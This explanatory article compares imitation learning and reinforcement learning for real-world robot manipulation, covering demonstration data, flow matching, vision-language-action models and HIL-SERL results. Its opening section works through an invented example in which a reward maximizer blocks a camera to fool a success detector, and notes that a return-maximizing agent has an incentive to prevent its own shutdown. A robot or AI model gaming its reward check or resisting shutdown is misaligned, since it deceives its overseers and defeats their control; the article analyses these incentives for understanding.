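# Imitation and reinforcement learning for real-world robot skills, and the incentives each creates

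## Copying a demonstrator and maximizing a reward

In robot learning, a machine gets a skill from data, whereas engineers once wrote out the motions by hand. For skills that involve handling objects, such as grasping, folding or inserting, two kinds of data dominate. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, usually by driving the robot remotely, and the robot's software learns to reproduce the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself, and the training program receives a score for each attempt.

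Imitation and reinforcement learning can produce motions that a bystander couldn't tell apart, but they reinforce different things during training and so fail differently. A robot trained by imitation picks up its demonstrators' habits, good and bad, while one trained to maximize a reward may find ways to earn it that no demonstrator would have shown.

### The vocabulary, on one task

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a real robot arm several tasks, including pushing a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. Many times during an attempt, the arm's computer receives an observation, which consists of camera images and readings such as the gripper's position and the forces on it. The computer responds with an action, which here is a command to move the gripper slightly. The policy, written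 π, is the function that turns observations into actions, and it is nearly always a neural network. It usually assigns probabilities to many possible actions, and π(a|o) is the probability of action a given observation o.

An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. In the peg-insertion experiment in *RLIF* (2023), the policy sent ten commands a second and an episode lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds. A demonstration is a recording of a person driving the robot through the task (teleoperation), stored as pairs of observation and action.

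Reward is the number that the training program assigns to each step. For insertion, it is usually 1 if the part is in and 0 otherwise. On real robots, a second neural network often detects whether the part is in from camera images. *PAKT* (2026), whose four assembly tasks include peg and memory-card insertion, turns wrist-camera images into a success score between 0 and 1 and gives a reward of 1 whenever the score exceeds 0.85. Luo and colleagues typically train their detector on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect. The detector generally classifies more than 95% of its evaluation data correctly.

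Return is the sum of rewards over an episode. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, which makes quick success worth more than slow success, but the arithmetic below ignores this.) If the episode ends at the first reported success, the return is either 1 or 0, so the expected return is the probability that the detector reports success. The reward depends on the card only through the picture.

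*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the last term, advantage, as the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards, minus the policy's expected return from the same situation. Suppose the policy inserts the card 80% of the time from the gripper's current position, and a slight tilt to the left would raise that to 85%. The tilt has an advantage of 0.05.

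### The two objectives

Behaviour cloning is the commonest form of imitation learning; the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits the name to Bain and Sammut in 1996. It looks for the policy that does this:

> minimize E[ −log π(a|o) ], averaging over the pairs (o, a) in the recorded demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does this:

> maximize E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ], averaging over episodes that the robot itself performs under π.

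*RL²-VLA* (2026) gives essentially the same pair for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input and are built on a network pretrained on images and text. The quantity −log π(a|o) is close to zero when the policy gives the recorded action a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. It includes no term for reward or success, so a cloned policy reflects the purpose of the task only through the demonstrator's choices. *Ratatouille* (2025), on a mobile robot that learns to navigate around people, describes the task's objectives as implicit in the demonstrated behaviour.

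The two averages are also taken over different data. The first uses a fixed set of demonstrations, which the policy cannot change. The second uses episodes generated by the policy, so every change to the policy also changes the data used to evaluate it during training.

Both methods adjust the network in many small steps, and the steps are similar. Cloning moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises log π(a|o) for each recorded action, and it weights every action equally. The actor-critic algorithm that Gammelli and colleagues describe uses the same kind of step for actions the robot took itself, but multiplies each one by the action's estimated advantage. Actions that turned out better than average become more probable, and worse ones become less probable. If the robot's actions were replaced with the human's and every multiplier were set to one, the reinforcement learning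 step would be a cloning step.

Because of that multiplier, reinforcement learning scores actions by their consequences, while cloning compares them with a record. If a demonstrator always approached the slot at an angle out of habit, cloning reproduces the angle whether or not it is useful, while reinforcement learning creates an incentive to keep it only if it leads to reward. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen motions that nobody intended. If an odd movement in the first second raises the chance of a reported success in the fourth, that movement is reinforced, however the effect came about. In cloning, such a consequence can influence training only if the demonstrator had already acted on it.

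A cloned policy gets no signal about situations missing from the demonstrations, so small errors can grow as they carry the robot away from what was demonstrated. However, *LEROBOT* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of reward design and the lower risk from exploratory motion as the practical attractions of cloning. Gammelli and colleagues observe that reward functions are hard to design and can be exploited in ways the designer didn't intend. Cloning needs someone who can do the task, while reinforcement learning can work with a person or system that only recognizes when the task is done.

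Inverse reinforcement learning is an imitation method, but it doesn't fit neatly into either category because it infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximize it. "Copying" below means behaviour cloning.

### Three ways to insert a part

The numbers in this example are invented, but each ingredient exists on real robots. People demonstrate an insertion task many times, using three methods. Method A is the ordinary one. Method B is a little more careful and works more often. Method C is a fumble that leaves the part outside the socket and the gripper blocking the wrist camera. The success detector mistakes that blocked view for success 99% of the time, but it is always right on methods A and B. In this example, the choice of method is a single decision at the start of the episode.

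| Method | Share of demonstrations | True success | Reported success | Advantage, by reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 69% | 90% | 90% | −0.019 |
| B, careful | 30% | 96% | 96% | +0.041 |
| C, blocks the camera | 1% | 0% | 99% | +0.071 |

An ideal cloner, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it, reproduces the 69/30/1 shares exactly. The reason, given in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019), is that the cloning loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the demonstrators' distribution of actions and the policy's. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It depends on which distribution comes first, and it is zero only when the two match. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that minimizing the same loss amounts to maximum-likelihood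 estimation of the expert's distribution over whole trajectories, so the policy can be said to copy methods and not just single motions.

The cloner's true success rate is therefore 0.69 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0, or 90.9%, the same as its demonstrators' rate. It also fumbles as often as they do.

A policy that improves on the demonstrators can have a much higher cloning loss than one that copies them. A policy that uses the careful method B 98% of the time and the other two methods 1% each truly succeeds 95.0% of the time, clearly better than the demonstrators. Its cloning loss is 3.23 (in natural logarithms), against 0.66 for the faithful copy, because it makes the demonstrators' favourite method improbable. A policy that never fumbles has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to the fumbles in the record.

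Real cloners depart from the ideal in ways that can make the copy better or worse than the teacher. If the teacher fumbles once in a hundred attempts, 25 demonstrations have only about a 22% chance of including a fumble, so the copy may well be cleaner than the teacher. The choice of loss can make the copy worse. For continuous actions, some systems minimize the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action, as *Ratatouille* sets out. The best such prediction is an average, so if A comes in from the left and B from the right, the copy may head for the middle, a path neither took. Cadene and colleagues describe the usual remedy, generative models that represent several distinct ways of acting.

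When the detector's output is the robot's reward, the expected return of the 69/30/1 mixture is 0.909 plus 0.0099 for the falsely reported fumbles, or about 0.919. The last column of the table is each method's reported success minus this average. Method A, which people use most, is slightly below average, and method C is highest. An ideal maximizer of measured reward always uses method C, so it has a reported success rate of 99% but never inserts a part.

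Maximization can also outperform cloning. If the blocked camera fooled the detector 95% of the time instead of 99%, method B would have the highest measured reward. The ideal maximizer would then always use B and truly succeed 96% of the time, beating both the cloner and the people the cloner learned from. But if the blocked camera fooled the detector even slightly more often than B's 96%, the maximizer would always block the camera and be useless. The cloner succeeds 90.9% of the time in either case because it doesn't use the detector.

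An ordinary accuracy check would give the developers little warning. On the demonstrators' attempts, the detector errs only when someone fumbles, and then 99% of the time, so it is right in about 99% of all attempts. That is higher than the 95% that Luo and colleagues report for their classifiers, though they count individual data points and the example counts whole attempts. Luo and colleagues also sometimes gather extra examples to remove false positives. Accuracy on human behaviour weights each error by how often humans run into it, but a maximizer doesn't run into errors at the same rates.

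### Pressure, incentive and the question

Optimization pressure is how far training or selection by a score moves behaviour away from a reference policy, usually the imitator that training started from. KL divergence measures this shift. It is zero for the unchanged 69/30/1 copy, about 1.2 for a robot that always does B, and about 4.6 for one that always does C.

This usage comes from work on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tracks the divergence between a model before and after training on a learned reward, but warns against using it to compare different optimization methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a very small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal. The measure also depends on the starting policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures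 from a policy that acts at random, so a competent imitator is already far from zero even though it never received a reward.

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps achieve a goal, not for its own sake. If an operator switches the robot off halfway through an insertion, the return is zero, so an agent that maximizes return has an instrumental incentive to prevent the shutdown if one of its available actions would do so.

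Theories of instrumental goals attribute incentives of this kind to reward maximization in general. The question is whether competence gained by copying avoids both these incentives and the pressure. For pressure, the answer is partly a matter of definition, because an imitator that serves as its own reference policy is at zero distance from itself. This doesn't settle whether the imitator has the incentives. The demonstrators looked after their equipment and worked around obstacles in pursuit of their goals, and a faithful copy reproduces that behavior. It is much less clear whether the copy also has anything that should be called an incentive.

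Systems that use only imitation or only reward are also becoming less typical. Imitation still supplies most of the training. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) finds that most such models learn by supervised training on recorded actions. But many current systems copy first and add reward afterwards. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports success gains of 24 to 30% on real robots from doing this with several vision-language-action models, and *WISE* (2026) lists several other methods that do the same. Luo and colleagues instead include 20 to 30 demonstrations in the data that reinforcement learning uses from its first step. In all of these systems, people first show the robot roughly what to do, and the reward then determines which parts of that behavior it keeps.

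## Learning from teleoperated demonstrations

People usually show a robot what to do by driving it through the task. In a leader-follower rig, the operator moves a light pair of arms by hand and the robot's arms follow. Other rigs track the operator's body. For *Dexora Real World Dataset* (2025), operators controlled 36 separate movements, using an exoskeleton to steer the robot's arms and a Vision Pro headset to steer its hands.

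Hand-held grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. A person does the task with a robot-style gripper that carries a camera, and developers later convert the gripper's path into robot motions. Xiaomi (2026) used such recordings from more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops and industrial sites. However, a particular robot may be unable to make the recorded motions. Video of bare hands is even further from what a robot needs. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that such video does not capture joint torques, touch or the motor limits of any specific machine.

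While the operator drives the robot, a computer stores the robot's state and the camera images, and each moment becomes a training example, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains. The Dexora recordings hold 2.92 million frames in 40.5 hours, or 20 a second. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) ran household robots at 50 commands a second, each with 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. At that rate, one minute of driving yields 3,000 pairs of observation and action.

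Developers then clean the data. Black and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence rescaled every component of the action to run from −1 to 1. They set the scale by the 1st and 99th percentiles so that a few extreme movements couldn't distort it. People labelled the stages of long tasks with phrases such as "pick up the pillow". For the last stage of training, the team kept only successful episodes below a certain length. For the company's 2026 model π0.7, however, failed and slow recordings can stay in the training set with tags that describe their quality, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

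### When people do a task in two ways

A network trained to minimize squared error averages its demonstrators' choices, and the average can be worse than any of them. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), with the obstacle at 0. If the network outputs +1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it outputs 0, its squared error is always 1. Training therefore pushes the output towards 0, which steers the robot into the obstacle.

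Plain regression can still work when people do a task in roughly one way. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 representative papers and kept regression as a category alongside the newer generative methods. Those methods learn the distribution of demonstrated actions and sample from it, so if people sometimes went left and sometimes right, the robot does too.

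Diffusion Policy (2023) generates a robot's actions by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to recorded actions, and the network learns to predict that noise. To act, the robot's computer starts from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise until a usable motion remains (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, *SAIL*, 2025).

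Flow matching, which Black and colleagues use, learns a direction of travel from noise to action:

> minimize E[ ‖ f(a^τ, τ, o, ℓ) − (a − ω) ‖² ], where a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω.

Here a is a recorded sequence of actions, o is the observation and ℓ is the written instruction. The symbol ω stands for random numbers from a bell curve, as many as there are numbers in a. The value τ, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture: at τ = 0 the mixture a^τ is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. The network f sees the mixture and predicts a − ω, the straight line from the noise to the action. The double bars with the square add up the squared errors, and E averages over recordings, noise and values of τ. (Black and colleagues print the target as ω − a. With that sign, the computer has to subtract the network's output where this version adds it.)

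To produce a motion, the computer starts with new random noise and repeatedly changes it by a small step in a direction the network computes anew each time. π0.5 takes ten such steps.

This loss is also a squared error, so the network still averages, but it avoids the earlier problem by averaging only over the recordings that could have produced the mixture it is given. In the obstacle example, suppose that halfway along (τ = 0.5) the running value is 0.3. A recording of +1 would have needed noise of −0.4 to give that mixture, while a recording of −1 would have needed noise of +1.6, which is less likely. The odds are 77 to 23 in favour of right, so the average direction points right. The next step moves the value further right, which increases those odds. With an ideal network and small enough steps, every start above zero ends at +1 and every start below zero ends at −1, so only a start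 at exactly zero ends at the obstacle.

Sampling creates another problem, because a policy that drew a new sample for every command, 50 times a second, could start left and switch to right on the next command. Action chunking reduces this risk. The policy outputs a sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy produces the next sequence. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers, 2023) and Diffusion Policy both use this method. Chunking also gives the network time to compute and leaves fewer decision points at which small errors can start to compound. Chunking alone wouldn't prevent averaging, because the average of a leftward path and a rightward path still runs through the middle.

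Consecutive chunks can also predict diverging paths, which Arachchige and colleagues observed making the arm jerk. No method has proved best for every task. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) tested several imitation algorithms on one difficult two-armed task and found that they differed in performance, ease of use and tolerance of disturbances.

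### Pretraining a vision-language-action model

A policy trained from scratch has to learn what a plate looks like from the same demonstrations that teach it to pick one up. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts with knowledge from earlier training on images and text. HeadTopics' *ロボット基盤モデルの現状と課題*, a Japanese overview, describes how RT-2 represented robot actions as tokens, the units of text that language models process. The same network could then learn from both web pages and robot recordings. Predicting tokens also avoids the averaging problem, because the network can assign 50% probability to "left" and 50% to "right".

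But tokens are slow to produce. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, produced about six actions a second on a single consumer graphics card. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) splits the work between a large model in a data centre and a small action decoder on the robot. Black and colleagues train with tokens first, because that is faster, then switch to flow matching to run the robot.

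The first stage, pretraining, lasts 280,000 steps. The network learns to predict the next token in a mixture of robot recordings, stage labels, image captions and questions about pictures. Only 2.4% of the examples come from mobile robots doing housework, the model's intended job. The rest come from other robots, the web and similar sources.

The second stage lasts 80,000 steps and focuses on housework. The developers add a smaller network, the action expert, and train it with a flow-matching loss while the main network continues to predict tokens. The total loss is the token loss plus α times the flow-matching loss, where α is 0 in the first stage and 10 in the second. Human experts also tell the robot which subtask to do next while the learned policy moves the arms, and the model learns to predict their choices. When it runs, the model names a subtask and then generates the motion for it.

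Performance fell significantly when the team left out other robots' recordings, whether from fixed arms in homes or from laboratory robots. Leaving out web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of objects absent from the robot data. The team also varied the number of locations in the housework data from 3 to 104. With all 104, the model did about as well in unfamiliar test homes as a version trained on data from those homes.

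Fine-tuning a pretrained model for a new task usually means further imitation training on a small set of new demonstrations. Pretraining on robot data makes a large difference. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) compares the company's π0.6 model with an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data, after both were fine-tuned on a series of household chores. The ordinary model completed none of the tasks and got through 9% of the steps on average, while π0.6 got through 72%.

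### What demonstrations cost

Demonstrations can be short. Those in the *Dexora Real World Dataset* average 12 seconds, so 100 of them come to about 20 minutes of recording. Teaching a hard task takes much longer. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of its chores, and about eight hours for turning a sock inside out. ABC-130K, which *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduces as the largest open teleoperation dataset, has more data per task. Voxel51's *ABC-130k → FiftyOne (Native Multimodal MCAP)* lists 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours for 195 tasks, an average of about 690 episodes and 18 hours per task. The average episode lasts about a minute and a half.

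Companies now claim to need much less data per task. The robotics start-up Generalist says in *GEN-1* (April 2026) that each of its headline results took only about one hour of robot data. It claims that a later model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. These figures exclude pretraining, which for GEN-1 used more than half a million hours of recordings.

No one drove a robot for half a million hours. Generalist says that its base models learned from people wearing low-cost recording devices and that this data includes no robots at all. LiberAI (2026) likewise trained its Liber-0 model on more than 2.2 million hours of human experience, including video and recordings from sensor gloves. The largest collections of 2025 and 2026 are therefore mostly recordings of people:

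| Collection | Date | Hours | How people made the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 housework data (Black and colleagues) | April 2025 | about 400 | Mobile robots in about 100 homes |
| GEN-0 (Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*) | November 2025 | 270,000 | Wearable devices |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | April 2026 | over 500,000 | Wearable devices |
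| ABC-130K (Voxel51) | June 2026 | 3,553 | Teleoperated two-armed stations |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (Xiaomi) | July 2026 | 100,000, plus 7,200 on robots | Hand-held grippers, then robots in homes |
| Liber-0 (LiberAI) | November 2026 | over 2.2 million | Video and sensor gloves |
| NVIDIA Human-1M (O'Shei) | November 2026 | 1 million, of which 100,000 public | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

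O'Shei argues that collecting teleoperated data on NVIDIA's scale would take decades, but the time depends on the size of the fleet. A hundred stations recording 2,000 hours a year each would reach 100,000 hours in six months and a million in five years. Somebody would have to buy, house and repair the robots, though, whereas a person wearing a glove can record demonstrations without one.

The value of an hour of human data depends on its source. LiberAI reports that 10,000 hours of glove recordings worked better for pretraining than 2 million hours of web video. In another of its tests, training on a quarter of the robot demonstrations plus a full set of glove demonstrations gave a progress score of 75.6, compared with 72.8 for all the robot demonstrations alone. The two full sets were the same size, so the mixture contained 25% more demonstrations in total. The result supports using gloves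 as a cheap substitute for most teleoperation, but it doesn't show that a glove demonstration is as good as a robot one.

### How well copying alone works

The best-known results for imitation without reward come from the companies that build the models, and their tests differ too much for the results to be ranked. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, jobs that often took two to five minutes. The team reports consistent success in all three homes, but its score, averaged over ten trials per task, is roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink scores about 50%. With only ten trials, luck can also affect the results a lot. A robot with a true success rate of 74% has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding ten times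 in a row.

Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics used chores that an outside roboticist, Benjie Holson, had proposed as challenges. They include using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. By the company's own measurement, its fine-tuned policies succeeded 52% of the time on average, and its post gives no trial counts. Even so, 52% is probably a better guide to how well imitation works on a new and difficult chore than results on tasks a company picked for itself.

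Generalist reports higher success rates with more data. In its tests, GEN-0's best success rates reached 99% in certain cases, after fine-tuning on more than 550 hours of task-specific data. When the company later compared models on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, fine-tuned GEN-0 succeeded 50%, 81% and 62% of the time, while versions with no pretraining succeeded 2%, 13% and 42% of the time. GEN-1 reached 99% on all three, but its developers also used reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can't account for the whole improvement.

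Some evidence comes from paid work. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.6 by imitation to pack orders for a partner company and found that it succeeded more often than π0.5. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts the speed at 165 items an hour.

Success is much lower without any robot demonstrations of the task. LiberAI tested Liber-0 ten times on each of 60 tasks proposed by GPT-6, and it succeeded in 216 of the 600 trials (36%). Its success rate was 63.5% on pick-and-place tasks but only 10.5% on the hardest group, which included tasks with many steps. Current models seem to transfer simple motions to new tasks fairly well, but still need demonstrations for longer tasks.

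### Whether a copy can beat its demonstrator

An ideal cloner can at best equal its demonstrator, but there are several ways a real system can do better.

One way a policy can be steadier than the operators it learns from is by averaging out their noise. Suppose the right movement is 10 mm and operators miss it at random by about 3 mm. The average of 25 independent recordings misses by only about 0.6 mm. Averaging helps when operators vary around one good motion, but it does harm when they choose between two, which is how it steered the robot into the obstacle. It also can't remove an error that all the operators share. A perfect generative policy would reproduce the operators' random variation as well as their choice between motions, so it would lose some of this benefit.

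Discarding failed demonstrations also helps. In the earlier insertion example, the demonstrators used an ordinary method 69% of the time, a careful one 30% and a useless fumble 1%, and they succeeded 90.9% of the time. Keeping only the true successes removes the fumbles and raises the careful method's share to 31.7%. A policy that perfectly imitated the remaining demonstrations would succeed 91.9% of the time.

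Black and colleagues filtered their data by success, so selection by outcome can partly shape even a policy with no reward in its loss. This selection is weak, though. If the developers in the example filtered with the faulty detector, which labels 99% of fumbles as successes, the share of fumbles would grow only from 1% to about 1.08%, whereas a reward maximizer trained with the same detector would fumble every time. One round of filtering can multiply any method's share by at most one divided by the average pass rate, a limit of 1.09 in this example.

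The clearest gain is in speed. Demonstrators are slow, partly because teleoperation is awkward, but a robot doesn't have to replay their motions at the recorded speed. Running the commands faster tends to fail, because the arm lags behind its targets and ends up in positions that the training data doesn't cover. Arachchige and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built SAIL to deal with this. They train the policy to predict the positions the arm reached, rather than the commanded positions that most developers use, and add a controller that tracks those predictions closely. SAIL also slows down for delicate moments, such as when the gripper closes.

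SAIL ran up to four times as fast as the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times as fast on real robots. On five simulated tasks, its success rates stayed within five percentage points of the same kind of policy at normal speed. On seven real tasks with ten trials each, SAIL succeeded 48 times out of 70, while a policy that was simply sped up succeeded 34 times. SAIL folded cloth successfully in only three of ten trials. The real-robot comparison didn't include a policy running at normal speed, so it doesn't show how much the extra speed reduced reliability.

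A model trained on demonstrations can also do a task on a robot that nobody used to demonstrate it. The Decoder reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial two-armed robot for which its developer, Physical Intelligence, had collected no folding data. According to the company, experienced human operators did about equally well the first time they tried the task on that robot.

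These gains all come from rearranging or cleaning up what people did. Speeding up a motion requires a designer to decide that faster is better, and filtering requires someone to judge which attempts succeeded. Cloning alone gives the robot no way to discover that the careful insertion method works more often than the ordinary one, and no incentive to look for a method that no demonstrator used. Demonstrations also don't teach the robot how objects behave at speeds nobody demonstrated. In one of SAIL's simulated tasks, for example, the faster arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

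## Learning from reward on real robots and in simulation

A robot that practises under a reward can find the careful insertion method without being shown it. It usually needs many attempts, because each one yields little information. In Luo and colleagues' memory-card task, an attempt lasts up to 100 steps, and the action at each step consists of six numbers. A 100-step demonstration provides a target for all 600 numbers, whereas a failed attempt provides only a single 0, which doesn't indicate which numbers were wrong.

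Until the first success, every attempt earns 0, so the robot can't tell from the reward which actions are better. Suppose a task needs five correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A robot choosing at random gets all five right about once in 1,024 attempts. At 15 seconds per attempt, including the reset, that is more than four hours of practice for one success. If the robot got a reward after each correct choice, it would need about four tries per choice, or 20 in all.

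Long tasks have this problem even when the robot starts out fairly competent. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) approximate the success rate of a long task by multiplying the success rates of its stages. A robot that completes each of five stages 90% of the time and a sixth 20% of the time finishes the whole task about 12% of the time. If it improves its grasp in the second stage, it usually gets no reward, because the sixth stage still fails. Su and colleagues therefore reward each difficult stage separately, so the robot practises stretches of 3 to 15 seconds instead of whole tasks of 20 to 120 seconds.

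Luo and colleagues trained robots from scratch, without demonstrations or human corrections, on three real-world tasks: inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel and flipping an object in a pan. The robots never succeeded at any of them.

### What practice on a real machine requires

A person or a program has to judge every attempt. Luo and colleagues mostly use a trained image classifier, but a person scores each attempt at whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Su and colleagues had AI coding agents write programs that check for success. The programs worked unaided for lifting toy bricks and plugging in cables. They were less reliable for putting earbuds in their case, because an earbud seated in the case looks much like one resting on top. A person checked those results.

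The scene also has to return to its starting state after each attempt. A scripted motion can pull a memory card out of its slot, but in Luo and colleagues' experiments, people reset the dashboard, the Jenga tower and several other tasks. In Su and colleagues' tests, the robot could put a brick back on the table but couldn't pull out a seated earbud.

Resets and pauses take up much of a training session. The memory-card policy trained on 32,000 steps at ten steps a second, or 53 minutes of motion in a 90-minute session. The policy for fitting a timing belt onto pulleys trained on 108,000 steps, or three hours of motion in a six-hour session.

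Practice also means trying actions that nobody has checked. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, warn that random exploration wears out the robot, the workspace and the objects. They had tuned the controller carefully, but when they trained an existing method, IBRL, to insert a peg, the arm twice pressed on the board hard enough to trigger a fault and shut down. Their own method, which chooses at each step between a cloned policy's action and a newly learned one, caused no such faults. Two faults are too few to establish a difference in safety, but they show that careful tuning doesn't remove the risk.

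Luo and colleagues limit the force in the arm's controller. The policy sets a target position ten times a second, and a controller running 1,000 times a second pulls the gripper towards it like a damped spring. Leaving out two correction terms, the force is:

> F = k_p · e + k_d · ė

Here e is the gap between the gripper and its target, ė is how fast that gap changes, and k_p and k_d set stiffness and damping. A target deep inside the motherboard would produce a large gap and a dangerous force. A softer spring would reduce the force but make the arm less accurate, so the developers cap the gap at a distance Δ. The gap can then change by at most 2Δ in one cycle, so even a bad move can't produce a force greater than k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f, where f is the number of cycles per second.

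### How HIL-SERL learns

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), starts with the 20 to 30 demonstrations and the success classifier described earlier. It then trains with RLPD, a 2023 algorithm that learns from earlier data and new practice together.

RLPD trains two networks. One is the policy. The other is the Q-function, Q(o, a), which estimates the first of the two quantities in the definition of advantage: the expected return from taking action a after observation o and then following the policy. The Q-function learns by minimizing this loss:

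> L_Q = E[ ( Q(o, a) − ( r + γ · E[ Q̄(o′, a′) ] ) )² ]

Each stored step contains an observation o, an action a, a reward r and the next observation o′. The action a′ is what the current policy would do next. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function, which keeps the target from shifting too fast. The discount factor γ, which is 0.97 for the memory card, shrinks later rewards.

The loss passes information about success backwards through an attempt. The last step before a success has a target of 1 because the attempt ends there. Once the network has learned that, the step before it gets a target of 0.97, the one before that 0.94, and so on. A single reward at the end therefore teaches the network to rank actions taken several seconds earlier.

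The policy learns by minimizing a second loss:

> L_π = −E[ Q(o, a) + α · H(π(·|o)) ], with a drawn from the policy.

The first term moves the policy towards actions with high Q-values. H is entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability across actions, so the second term rewards the policy for continuing to try different ones. The algorithm adjusts the weight α during training.

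Discounting can greatly affect speed. Imitation took an average of 8.3 seconds to insert the memory card, and HIL-SERL took 4.8. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.97, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 2.9 times as much as one after 8.3 seconds.

Human data has a large influence on training because each batch takes half its steps from a store of human data and half from a store of everything recorded during practice. Twenty ten-second demonstrations would come to 2,000 steps. Once the memory-card robot had added 32,000 steps of its own, the demonstrations would make up about 6% of the total but still supply half of each batch.

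However, neither loss has a term for matching the human's actions. A demonstration gives the Q-function an example of an action that led to success, and the policy moves towards that action only while no other action has a higher Q-value. HIL-SERL can therefore start from demonstrations and end up with quite different motions.

An operator watches the training and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections worked best. They advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the Q-function overestimate returns and can destabilize training.

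Several practical choices simplify the learning problem. The image network is pretrained on ordinary photographs. The policy's position readings and commands are relative to the gripper rather than the room, which helps the policy work even if the motherboard moves. A separate Q-function controls whether the gripper opens, closes or stays as it is, with a small penalty for each gripper action to discourage needless opening and closing.

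### Results against imitation

HIL-SERL's tasks range from assembling shelves and computer parts to the Jenga whip. On most of them, Luo and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, which also collects human corrections but learns by imitating them. To match HIL-SERL, they cloned a policy from the same number of demonstrations, then ran it for the same number of episodes with a comparable number of interventions. Corrections were impractical for the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, so for those they only cloned policies, from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

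| Task | HIL-SERL training | Imitation success | HIL-SERL success | Cycle time, imitation | Cycle time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
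| Average of all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Averaged over the tasks, the success rate was 101% higher in relative terms and cycles were 1.8 times faster. Every task except the timing belt took 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

Both methods had roughly equal amounts of human data and robot episodes, so the comparison is good evidence that learning from reward made better use of them. On the pan-flipping task, cloning succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200, though more demonstrations might have helped imitation on some other tasks. None of the imitation baselines started from a pretrained vision-language-action model, so the gap could be smaller against a current imitation method.

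Corrections were important too. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, HIL-SERL's success rate fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, though it stayed at 100% on pan flipping. In simulation, Dodeja and colleagues similarly found that RLPD without interventions learned to lift a cube but never to sort a can or fit a nut onto a peg.

Each success rate comes from 100 trials (ten for the complete shelf assembly). A policy with a true success rate of 97% would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score, so the trained policies are probably very reliable under the test conditions. But Luo and colleagues report no repeated training runs with different random seeds, so their results don't establish how often the same training method would produce a policy that good. The test conditions were also narrow. For the memory card, the gripper's starting position varied by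 4 cm in each horizontal direction and its angle by six degrees.

### Why the policies recover

Luo and colleagues tested some of the trained policies by interfering with them. When someone forced the gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot grasped the panel again. When a panel jammed, the robot lifted both arms, broke contact and tried again. They showed these tests on video, without giving success rates.

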